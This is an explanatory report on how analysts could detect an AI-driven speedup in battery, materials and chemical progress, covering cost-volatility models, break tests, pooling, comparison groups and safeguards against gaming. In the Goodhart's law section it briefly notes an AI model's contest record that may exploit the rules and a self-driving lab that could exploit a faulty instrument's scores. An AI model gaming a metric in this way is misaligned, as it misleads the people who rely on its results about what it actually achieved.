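To recognize a speedup in batteries or any other technology, an analyst has to tell a lasting change of pace from a few lucky years. Cost data are best for estimating how long that takes, because researchers have a tested model of how much costs normally vary. If a technology's cost falls by about 10% a year and AI triples that pace, an analyst would need one to six years of new prices for an even chance of detecting the change, depending on whether faster progress is also more erratic. Detecting a doubling would take four to 14 years. Stricter standards of proof can double these times, which also exclude the years before a discovery reaches the market.

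### A model of normal progress

Farmer and Lafond describe the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

ln C(t) = ln C(t − 1) − d + e(t)

where C(t) is the cost in year t, d is the drift and e(t) is that year's random shock. The shocks follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of K, the volatility. A positive d means that costs fall on average. Because the scale is logarithmic, a drift of 10% is a yearly fall of 9.5%, and a drift of 30% is a yearly fall of 26%.

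Shocks in this model are permanent. Suppose a battery costs $100, the drift is 10% a year downward, and an unlucky year keeps the price at $100. The model then predicts $90 for the following year. An analyst who instead fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price would treat the bad year as a temporary deviation and predict $82.

Since shocks accumulate, costs can end up far from their expected path. With a drift of 10%, Farmer and Lafond expected solar modules to cost 82% less in 2030 than in 2013, but they still gave a probability of about 5% that modules would cost more.

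They kept the 53 of their 66 cost series that showed statistically significant improvement. The 13 they dropped include gasoline, crude oil and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive in their data. They then tested the model by forecasting from past dates (hindcasting). For each technology and each possible starting year, they estimated the drift from the five latest yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

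The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the model predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as it should have been if each year's shock were independent. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over:

e(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t − 1)

where v(t) is the new surprise in year t and θ is the share that repeats a year later. A θ of 0.63 matched the errors best, which implies a correlation of 0.45 between successive yearly changes. Estimating θ separately for each technology gave a weighted average of only 0.25, but most of the series are too short for a reliable estimate.

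Farmer and Lafond also found that forecasts became more accurate as they used more past years, up to the 16 they tested, which is encouraging for anyone who needs a baseline. The improvement was roughly what one would expect if each technology's drift were constant. They see several clear structural breaks in their data, but these were too small or too rare to ruin the forecasts.

### A test for a change of pace

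Under this model, the natural estimate of the drift is the average of the yearly changes. If the shocks are independent, the average of n changes has a variance of K²/n. An analyst who wants to compare the years before and after some date can add the variances of the two averages, because the two periods share no changes. The test for a structural break is then

z = (new drift − old drift) / √(K_new² / n_new + K_old² / n_old)

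where n_new and n_old are the numbers of yearly changes in each period. The denominator is the standard error of the difference. A common rule is to report a break when z is above 2, which happens by chance about 2% of the time if the pace has not changed.

If the true difference is exactly two standard errors, the estimate is equally likely to land above or below it, so the analyst has an even chance of detecting the break. Setting z to 2 and solving for the number of new years gives

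n_new = K_new² / ((new drift − old drift)² / 4 − K_old² / n_old)

To use this formula, the analyst needs a volatility. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement goes with more noise:

K = 0.02 + 0.76 × d

A technology with a drift of 10% therefore has a typical volatility of 9.6%. With a 30-year baseline, K_old² / n_old is 0.096² / 30, or about 0.0003. If the pace triples, the drift rises by 0.20, from 0.10 to 0.30, and the first term in the denominator is 0.01. If the volatility stays at 9.6%, the wait before the speedup shows is 0.0092 / 0.0097, or about one year. If the pace doubles instead, the wait is about four years.

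Technologies differ greatly in how clearly a speedup would show. Here are solar modules and five chemicals from Farmer and Lafond's data, with the wait for a tripling if the noise stays the same:

| Technology | Years of data | Drift | Volatility | Years to show a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVC plastic | 23 | 7% | 6% | 1 |
| Solar modules | 34 | 10% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Polystyrene | 26 | 6% | 9% | 2.5 |
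| Ammonia | 13 | 7% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Methanol | 16 | 8% | 14% | 4 |
| Aluminum | 40 | 2% | 8% | 27 |

What matters most is the ratio of drift to volatility. Aluminum has the longest record in the table, but its cost fell so slowly that even a tripled pace would be hard to see among the ordinary swings. (The chemical prices are more than 50 years old, so the waits are illustrations and not forecasts.)

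Even when the estimated wait is one year, a single year of data can show that something unusual happened, but not that it will last. The 45% fall in the price of storage battery packs in 2025 would have counted as a break under the test, but it partly reversed a year later. The fall was about 3.5 standard errors beyond the long-run trend for lithium-ion cells, if their volatility follows the formula. Performance can also rise in steps separated by periods of little improvement, as it did in research by Sood and Tellis on 14 technologies in four markets, cited in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026). In its first year, a new step would look the same as a lasting speedup.

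### Why monthly prices would not help much

If prices follow a random walk, collecting them monthly instead of yearly barely shortens the wait. The average rate of change depends only on the first and last price, whether it is calculated from monthly or yearly changes, because the prices in between cancel out. More frequent data do improve the estimate of volatility, and they help if much of the noise comes from errors in measuring each price.

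Frequent data are far more useful when shocks don't accumulate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tested a method for detecting accelerations in AI models' abilities, using simulated data in which ability rises linearly, then at a faster constant rate. With many models released each year and moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the normal level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, while the size of the acceleration made little difference.

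This quick detection came with frequent false alarms. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. On real data, it put the break in April 2024, after which abilities grew 1.95 times as fast, just short of the twofold threshold. Its developers recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. A battery analyst with only yearly prices can expect a worse trade-off between speed and false alarms.

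### Whether faster progress is noisier

The largest uncertainty in these waits is how volatile a technology becomes when it speeds up. Under Farmer and Lafond's formula, tripling a 10% drift would raise volatility from 9.6% to 24.8%. The wait for an even chance of detection would be 0.0615 / 0.0097, or 6.3 years instead of one.

A third possibility lies between these two. Suppose AI literally fits three ordinary years of research and production into one. Each new year would then contain three years' worth of shocks as well as three years' worth of progress. The variance would triple, and the volatility would rise by the square root of three, to 16.6%. The waits under the three assumptions, in years, are:

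| Speedup | Noise stays at 9.6% | Each year contains several ordinary years | Noise follows the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.2 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 2.9 | 6.3 |
| 5 times | under 1 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 times | under 1 | under 1 | 3.0 |

In the last column, even an enormous speedup takes more than two years to show, because the noise grows almost in proportion to the progress. The wait approaches 2.3 years as the speedup grows.

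The formula comes from comparing different technologies, so it doesn't show what happens when one technology accelerates. Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect the pattern, but they suggest two explanations. One is that investors trade off risk against return, so fast-improving technologies are also risky. The other is that faster improvement amplifies fluctuations, in which case an AI speedup would also make progress noisier. Under the first explanation, it might not.

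The formula also rests on few fast-improving technologies. Only five of the 53 had a drift above 12%: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. None is a bulk material or a battery. Transistors had a drift of 50% and a volatility of 24%, well below the 40% volatility that the formula gives. In an alternative fit by Farmer and Lafond, on logarithmic scales, volatility rises more slowly with drift. With that fit, a doubling would show after about 11.5 years instead of 13.5, and a tripling after 4.7 instead of 6.3.

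Planning with the formula is still safer than assuming constant noise, because rapid change in an industry tends to bring shortages, gluts and delays in opening new factories, all of which move prices. If the noise turns out to be lower, the analyst can see this in the new data and report a break sooner.

A longer baseline would not shorten the wait much. Knowing the pre-AI drift perfectly would cut it from 13.5 to 11.8 years for a doubling and from 6.3 to 6.2 years for a tripling. Shortening the baseline to 14 years would raise the waits to 16 and 6.6 years. With a decade or two of good pre-AI data, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the new period.

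An experience curve would not remove the noise either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* found that experience-curve forecasts usually miss when Moore's law forecasts do, so most of the surprises must have causes other than a sudden change in factory output.

### Stricter standards and noisier technologies

An even chance of detection is a low standard, since half of all real speedups of that size would go unnoticed. For an 80% chance, the true difference has to be 2.84 standard errors instead of 2, to allow for estimates that fall below the true value. This raises the wait to detect a tripling from 6.3 to 13 years.

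Correlation between successive years has a similar effect. When part of a shock repeats, two bad years are less informative than two independent ones. Over a long period, the variance of the average change is multiplied by

(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

which is 1.9 if θ is 0.63. A tripling then takes about 12 years to show, or about nine if θ is 0.25.

Solar modules have a volatility of 15%, about 1.6 times what the formula gives for their drift. If that ratio held after a speedup, a tripling of the drift would take 16 years to show, using their 33 yearly changes as the baseline. If the volatility stayed at 15% instead, a tripling would take 2.4 years to show and a doubling would take 12 years.

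The next table combines these cases. Except for the even chance in the first column, each column changes one condition, and in all of them the noise grows with speed. The waits are in years:

| Speedup | Even chance | 80% chance | Correlated shocks (θ = 0.63) | Solar's volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 13.5 | 32 | 29 | 40 |
| 3 times | 6.3 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| 5 times | 4.0 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
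| 10 times | 3.0 | 6 | 5 | 7 |

When shocks are correlated and the chance of detection must be 80%, the wait is longer than under either condition alone, and a tripling takes 26 years to show. If the noise grows with speed, a single price series is unlikely to confirm a doubling within a decade, the period in which the Genesis Mission aims to double research productivity.

### Pooling many technologies

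An analyst can detect a speedup sooner by averaging the pace of many technologies. If AI speeds up all of them, the average rises as much as each individual pace does, while some of the random shocks cancel out. With 50 independent series, the average would have one-fiftieth the variance of a single series, and even a doubling of the pace would show in the first year.

The shocks are not independent, however. One reason, as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) points out, is that the same innovation may reduce the cost of two technologies. Energy prices, recessions and tariffs also affect many products at once. If every pair of series has a correlation of ρ, then N series are only as informative as

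N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 50 series and a correlation of 0.2, this is 50 / 10.8, or about 4.6. Adding more series hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1 / ρ, which is five.

A correlation of 0.2 is plausible, though the evidence comes from production rather than costs. In *Sectoral vs. Aggregate Shocks*, Foerster, Sarte and Watson (2008) studied the output of 117 US industrial sectors and found that a few shared factors accounted for about 90% of the quarterly variation in total growth. Their later presentation (2011) gives an average correlation of 0.19 between the sectors' quarterly growth rates from 1972 to 2007, with 0.27 before 1984 and 0.11 afterwards. At those last two values, 50 series would be worth about 3.5 and 7.8 independent ones.

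Pooling even 4.6 independent series would greatly shorten the wait. If all 50 technologies had a drift of 10% and the noise grew with speed, the time needed to detect a speedup would fall from 13.5 to 2.6 years for a doubling and from 6.3 to 1.3 years for a tripling.

These gains depend on AI speeding up every technology in the pool. If AI triples the pace of ten technologies and doesn't affect the other 40, the average pace rises by only 40%, and the pooled test needs about six years to detect the change even if the noise doesn't grow. Under the same assumption, any one of the ten accelerated series would show the change in about a year. A pool should therefore contain technologies that AI is likely to affect, but the analyst has to choose them before looking at the results, because picking the ten fastest of 50 series afterwards will always produce an apparent speedup.

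A useful pool would also need current data. INET Oxford, a University of Oxford research institute, is building a public collection of data on technological change, which Our World in Data will host. The collection will focus on the energy transition and AI, so it could supply series for batteries and solar power but probably few for chemicals.

### Adding the delay before products reach the market

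These waits all begin when costs start to fall faster, which may be years after research speeds up. Suppose AI triples the pace of battery research in January 2027. If every improvement took five years to reach the market, prices would start to fall faster in 2032, and an analyst would have an even chance of detecting the change by 2038. For new materials that take 15 years, the dates would be 2042 and 2048.

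Some improvements arrive sooner than others, which makes the change in prices gradual and harder to detect. Suppose the delays are spread evenly between five and 15 years. Prices would follow their old trend until 2032, then fall a little faster each year until they were falling three times as fast in 2042. If the noise grew with the pace, the test would need about 12 years of data from the start of the change instead of 6.3, so the analyst would wait until 2044. Even with constant noise, the test would need nearly eight years instead of one.

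The delay also makes it harder to know which years to compare. If an analyst starts the new period in 2027, it will include five ordinary years, which will make the speedup look smaller. If the analyst instead picks the start date after seeing when prices began to fall faster, chance variation will look like a real change in the trend.

### When nobody knows the date of the break

The test so far, which econometricians call a Chow test, assumes that the analyst chose the break date in advance. If the date is unknown, the usual method is to run the test at every possible date and keep the largest result. The largest of many results is often high by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. For a test of one coefficient, such as the drift, the critical value at the 5% level rises from 3.84 to 8.85 (Zivot, *Lectures on Structural Change*, 2003). These values are squared, so the threshold goes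 from about two standard errors to three. When noise grows with speed, the wait for an even chance of detection becomes about 36 years for a doubling and 15 for a tripling.

The search also usually skips the first and last 15% of the data, where breaks are hard to identify. With a 30-year baseline, the standard search therefore cannot place the start of a speedup within about the last five years, however large the speedup is.

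When a series is short, analysts can work out the threshold by simulation. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI models judge research experiments, searched for a break in two measures of progress, then generated 3,000 artificial series with no break and repeated the search on each. The search found a break at least as large as the real one in 0.3% of the artificial series for the first measure and 12% for the second, so *TasteVal* kept a single trend for the second. It made the artificial series by shuffling deviations from a straight line. For battery prices, an analyst should shuffle the yearly changes instead, so that shocks accumulate as they do in real prices.

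Experts can be slow to recognize a real break in a trend, as they were with US productivity growth. It is now widely thought to have accelerated around 1995, as information technology spread. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* (van Norden, 2010) reports that economists' estimates of long-run growth changed little until 1999 and then jumped in 2000. As late as 1998, under ordinary statistical tests, the improvement still looked like part of the business cycle. The date of the break remained uncertain even afterwards. Van Norden cites *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001), which applied newer tests to manufacturing productivity and found breaks around 1994 in some series and in 1997 in others.

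Conclusions about whether progress has sped up can also change as statisticians revise old data and add new years. Van Norden describes a model by Kahn and Rich that estimates the probability that the US economy is in a period of low productivity growth. In September 2006, the model's estimate for a quarter in early 2006 was well under 10%. By December 2008, the estimate for that quarter was well over 95%, and 15 months later it was below 60%. Battery price data also change, because survey firms revise past figures and adjust them for inflation. An analyst should therefore treat a newly detected break as provisional for several years.

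### False alarms from searching many series

The more series an analyst examines, the more likely it is that one of them will appear to speed up by chance. At a threshold of two standard errors, a series with no change has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. Among 50 such independent series, the chance of at least one false alarm is 68%. A company or government that wanted to announce a success could pick out a series that appeared to speed up and present it alone.

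An analyst tracking 50 series can keep the chance of any false alarm at about 2% by requiring each series to pass 3.3 standard errors. A tripling of speed would then take about 18 years to show if the noise grew with speed. Pooling avoids most of this delay, because the analyst runs a single test on the average of the series. Repeating a test every year also adds false alarms. If the analyst checks after each of ten years and counts changes in either direction, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from about 5% to nearly 20%.

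*The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) searched for breaks in patent counts for AI and for robots that use AI, and found that they clustered around 2010 and 2011 across most fields of technology. Breaks that coincide in many series are more convincing than one in a single series, but they could also come from a shared shock, such as a change in patent rules. The study also lists events close to the estimated dates, but it identified these events only after finding the breaks. An explanation is usually easy to find after the fact, especially in a field as busy as AI, where almost any year has a suitable event.

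Solar prices stopped falling for several years in the 2000s, when manufacturers ran short of purified silicon, then fell very fast once supply caught up. A measurement that began near the end of the plateau would have falsely shown a large speedup. Farmer and Lafond attribute much of the uncertainty in their solar forecast to this departure from the trend.

A simplified example shows how the test can go wrong. Suppose prices normally fall by 10% a year on the logarithmic scale, but stand still for five years and then fall by 20% a year for another five. Average progress over the decade is exactly normal. If an analyst compares the last five years with the flat ones and assumes a volatility of 9.6%, the difference is 3.3 standard errors. Using a 30-year baseline instead reduces it to 2.2, but the analyst would still falsely report that progress had doubled. With the same baseline and solar's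 actual volatility of 15%, the difference is 1.4 standard errors and no longer indicates a speedup. The analyst therefore needs a baseline long enough to include earlier shortages and recoveries, to measure both the usual pace and how far prices can stray from it.

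## Separating AI from other causes and guarding against gaming

A break in a data series can show that progress has changed pace, but not why. If battery records start to rise twice as fast in 2029, AI could be the cause, but so could a wave of Chinese investment or a change in how laboratories report results. Analysts can narrow down the cause by comparing technologies whose researchers use AI heavily with similar ones whose researchers don't. They also need safeguards against faked progress, because a government or company that has promised a speedup has a strong reason to report one.

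### Difference in differences

The standard method, difference in differences, takes the change in a group that adopted AI and subtracts the change over the same years in a group that did not. Here are invented improvement rates for two battery technologies:

| | 2015–2022 | 2023–2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid electrolytes (heavy AI use) | 4% a year | 9% a year | +5 points |
| Lead-acid batteries (little AI use) | 3% a year | 5% a year | +2 points |
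| Difference | 1 point | 4 points | +3 points |

Solid electrolytes now improve by 9% a year, up from 4%, which is 2.25 times as fast. Lead-acid batteries also sped up, so something besides AI was probably helping both. If that other cause added two percentage points to each annual rate, solid electrolytes would have improved by 6% a year without AI, and AI made them improve 1.5 times as fast as they otherwise would have.

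This assumes that without AI both rates would have risen by the same amount, but they might have risen in the same proportion instead. The lead-acid rate rose by a factor of 1.67. The same factor would have raised the solid-electrolyte rate to 6.7%, so AI would have sped it up by a factor of only 1.35. Analysts should choose between these assumptions before they see the data.

With one technology in each group, anything that affected only solid electrolytes would look like an effect of AI. If the comparison group instead has 20 technologies with little AI use, the analyst can check for this by treating each in turn as the one that adopted AI and calculating its gap from the rest. If AI had no effect, solid electrolytes would have the largest of the 21 gaps only about 5% of the time.

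The comparison group also adds noise. For two technologies with the typical drift and volatility used earlier (10% and 9.6%) and a correlation of 0.2 between their shocks, using a comparison group increases the wait for an even chance of detecting a doubling from 4.2 years to 7.3, if noise doesn't grow with speed. Subtracting the comparison group reduces noise only if the correlation is above 0.5. The best match is therefore a technology that uses the same raw materials and is sold to the same customers, but such a technology is also likely to benefit from the same AI discoveries.

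### What can bias the comparison

Researchers tend to adopt AI first where they already have good data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in such fields, including chemistry and materials science. Those fields may have been speeding up anyway. Suppose the lead of solid electrolytes over lead-acid batteries had already grown from zero to two points between 2015 and 2022. If that trend had continued, the average lead in 2023–2030 would have been 3.3 points. The actual lead was four, so AI would account for only 0.7 of the three points. Analysts should always plot the gap between the groups for the years before adoption.

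AI's gains can also spill over into the comparison field. If one of the two points that lead-acid batteries gained came from methods that engineers copied from AI users, AI's true effect on solid electrolytes was four points instead of three. The estimate is instead too high if AI draws money and talented people out of the comparison field, because that field then slows down.

Chinese investment and policy are the hardest causes to separate from AI, because they may reach the same technologies in the same years as AI does. An analyst can compare laboratories within China that work on the same technology, some using AI and some not, so that national policy affects both groups. This comparison fails if the government gives AI users more money, so the analyst also has to record each laboratory's funding.

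Whole sciences are too similar in their use of AI to serve as the two groups. According to Stanford HAI, AI-related work made up 5.8% of papers in the physical sciences in 2025 and 8.8% in earth science. Comparing narrow technologies or individual laboratories would give more contrast. A lottery would give the cleanest comparison. If more teams apply to use an automated laboratory than it can serve, its funder could choose among the qualified applicants at random and track both winners and losers.

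### What studies of AI and science have found

Google DeepMind's release of protein shapes predicted by its AlphaFold2 program was close to an experiment, because the change had a clear date and did not depend on which laboratories were already doing well. Working out one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* describes how DeepMind released predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins almost overnight in July 2021.

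In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2026) found that the rate at which researchers determine structures by experiment has hardly changed since, but their choice of subject has. Research on proteins with no known structure rose by 23–32% relative to research on proteins that laboratories had already solved, according to a passage quoted by the AAUP-NC Genuine Intelligence Project, a blog. Such a relative rise can come largely from researchers switching topics. If 100 projects study each group at first, and later 112 study unsolved proteins and 90 study solved ones, the relative rise is 24%, but the total number of projects has grown by only 1%.

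Any breakthrough attracts attention and money, whether or not it involves AI. The Innovation Growth Lab therefore compared AlphaFold2 with other high-impact developments of the same period as well as with ordinary structural biology. A study of AI in battery research could likewise use an earlier breakthrough made without AI as a comparison.

Most AI tools spread gradually, so analysts have to decide when each researcher adopted them, and a bad rule can produce an apparent effect where none exists. The study that found AI users posting 36% more papers on arXiv counted authors as users from the first month in which software flagged one of their abstracts. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that this rule can make output appear to rise even when papers are flagged at random. Suppose an author posts one paper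 a month on average, at random times, and the software flags 20% of all papers at random. The month before the first flag cannot contain a flagged paper, so it averages only 0.8 papers. Later months average one, so output appears to have risen by 25%.

Renault and colleagues then repeated the study with meaningless flags in place of the AI detector. When they treated the first abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" as the start of AI use, output appeared to rise by about 45%, as much as in their replication with the real detector. When they applied the real detector to data from before ChatGPT existed, output still appeared to rise by about 12%.

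Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) reply in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* that the bias is real but too small to explain their result. They identified AI users from papers posted in 2023 and found that those users' output was 17–25% higher in early 2024 than in early 2022. That comparison has no control group, so it includes any general increase in posting. A stricter version with a control group gave a rise of about 7%, which they consider a lower bound. They do not claim that AI caused any of the increase. The 36% is probably too high, and even the 7% may partly reflect who chooses to use AI.

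An analyst who dated a battery laboratory's use of AI from its first paper to mention AI would make the same mistake. Purchase records and software logs are safer because they don't depend on how much the laboratory publishes.

Eventually, every similar field may use AI. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) shows one way to estimate what would have happened without it. The study weights several archives of papers so that their combination tracks the number of mathematics papers from 2018 to 2025. It then compares the actual number of mathematics papers in 2026 with the weighted combination for that year. Analysts could similarly compare battery prices with a weighted combination of the prices of several other manufactured products. If the makers of those products also use AI, the comparison will understate AI's effect.

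Comparisons between very different fields are harder to interpret. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in slope around January 2026. Reported security flaws in curl, a widely used data-transfer program, rose from nine in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, while none of seven series on algorithms and optimization clearly accelerated. AI may be better at finding flaws than at improving algorithms, but METR points out that people may also have spent much more money looking for flaws, and that AI companies may be keeping improved algorithms secret.

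Counting only discoveries in which AI is credited does not separate its effect from other causes. AI was credited in 15 of the 36 curl flaws, but the other 21 were still more than twice the total for 2025. Some researchers may have used AI without mentioning it, or more people may have been looking for flaws.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. This can happen without fraud. Battery makers normally raise specific energy through better chemistry, so a 10% gain is a sign of a better cell. Suppose a government paid for every extra watt-hour per kilogram. A company could then raise a cell from 270 to 297 Wh/kg by accepting a life of 600 charges instead of 1,000. The company would earn the payment, but the cell would deliver a third less energy over its life.

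AI could make gaming worse, because software that searches for the highest score will also find weaknesses in the scoring. METR covers one contest to train a small image-recognition program as fast as possible. An AI model produced the latest claimed record, but the organizers have not acknowledged it, and METR warns that the entry may exploit the rules. A self-driving laboratory could similarly exploit a faulty instrument by repeatedly choosing recipes that the instrument scores too highly.

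### Safeguards that apply to any measure

Analysts can avoid picking a convenient result by registering their test in advance. The registration would list the series, the baseline years, the comparison group, the date of the expected break and the threshold for reporting a speedup. Lists can easily shift. IFP notes, for example, that a Genesis Mission call for proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the mission's original 26 challenges.

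People can also use a public list to work out what to game. Analysts could therefore keep a second list secret and publish only its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. When they released the file years later, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that nobody had altered the list.

Outside certification, as on the solar-cell chart, prevents a laboratory from certifying its own results. For batteries, the certifier should also choose which cells to test. Otherwise a manufacturer could make 500 and submit only the best one. The certifier's income should not depend on any one company, so a shared fund or a government could pay the fees.

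Certifying every claim would be too expensive in most fields, but analysts could send a random sample to laboratories that try to reproduce the results. The laboratories should not know which recipes supposedly set records. If 10% of claims are false, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one false claim. Three failures in 30 would still be consistent with a false share of about 2% to 27%. To measure a speedup, analysts should also sample claims from before AI. If the number of claims doubled while the false share rose from 10% to 30%, the number of true claims would have grown by only 56%.

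Random checks also deter cheating. If inspectors test 10% of claims, a company that makes ten false ones has a 65% chance of getting caught.

Analysts can anonymously buy products on the market, test them and take them apart. A teardown of a battery shows how much its parts weigh and what the cathode contains, so a company could not pass off an old material as a new one. But a teardown cannot show whether AI helped find the material, and it comes years after the research.

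The last safeguard is to reward researchers for reporting failures, which they seldom publish. A funder could hold back the final 10% of a grant until the team has deposited all its results, including the failures. Paying for each failure separately would encourage cheap, pointless experiments, so the funder should count only failures from experiments that the team registered beforehand.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

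These safeguards don't cover progress that companies keep secret, but an outside evaluator with access to internal data can assess it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example from the AI industry. Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, data on computing, and forecasts, and let it interview staff. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment for 11 weeks without payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

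METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. On Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores, the speedup was 1.9 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the estimate had been about 1.7 before it included recent internal models, and that public models alone could support the view that the pace had hardly changed.

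METR also had to separate AI from other causes, and it had no similar company without AI for comparison. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen by a factor of 1.2 without AI, so AI multiplied it by about 1.7. METR calls the 80% estimate substantially uncertain.

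Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, and that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

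Giving an outsider access was still useful. Anthropic had published its own risk report in August. After seeing the private version and other data, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, which nobody outside Anthropic would otherwise have known.

### The equivalent for a battery or chemicals company

An evaluator could use a battery company's files to answer questions that can't be answered with public data. The evaluator would need the results of every cell test (including failures), the dates on which each project passed each stage, research spending, and logs showing which teams used AI and when. Old test records could provide a baseline from before AI, which outsiders could not reconstruct. At a chemicals company, the evaluator would look at the number of reactions tried per new product, yields, and the time from a laboratory recipe to full-scale production.

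An evaluator could compare teams that adopted AI early with teams in the same company that adopted it late, as the disavowed Toner-Rodgers paper claimed to do. The evaluator could also pick stored battery cells at random and have an independent laboratory retest them, a physical check with no equivalent at an AI company.

Secrecy would be a smaller obstacle if the evaluator published speedup ratios instead of recipes. Reporting that a company's cells now improve 1.8 times as fast as in 2015–2022 would not reveal what is in them, though rivals could still infer that something is working. To reduce that risk, an evaluator with access to several companies could publish only their combined speedup.

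In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that evaluators need expertise and independence, so they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. For batteries, that would exclude a testing firm that earns much of its income from the manufacturer, and probably a carmaker that buys the manufacturer's cells. The evaluator should check for both overstated and understated progress, because a start-up raising money may exaggerate its progress, while an established company may hide it from competitors.

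It is less clear why a battery company would agree. Anthropic invited evaluators because of public concern about the safety of its models, and few people worry that batteries are improving too fast. Governments could make access a condition of research grants or tax credits.

### Forecasting questions and their resolution rules

Forecasts made now could also serve as a baseline, because they record what experts expected before the results were known. No public forecasting question or expert panel appears to track whether AI has sped up batteries, materials or chemistry. The closest example is a pilot study about AI itself by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), in which forecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029. The organizers defined this by the growth over two years in "effective compute", the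 computing power used for AI adjusted for better algorithms. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently.

A question about physical technology needs a quantity with enough room to improve. Battery pack prices would be a poor choice for a five-year question. If prices fell 13% a year from $117 per kWh in 2026, they would reach $58 in 2031, but at three times that pace, in logarithmic terms, they would fall below $15. Raw materials alone might cost more than that, so prices would almost certainly not fall that fast, even if AI had tripled the pace of research.

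Certified solar cell efficiency would work better over a shorter period. The record for perovskite-on-silicon cells was 35.5% in July 2026 and had been growing by 1.7% a year. At that rate it would reach 37.3% by July 2029, and at three times that rate 41.2%. Forecasters could estimate the chance that the NLR chart will show such a cell at 41% or more by July 31, 2029. The organizers would have to specify whether the test date or publication date counts, the minimum cell size, and what happens if NLR stops updating the chart. A yes outcome would not show that AI was responsible, so they should ask a matching question about a type of solar cell whose developers make little use of AI.
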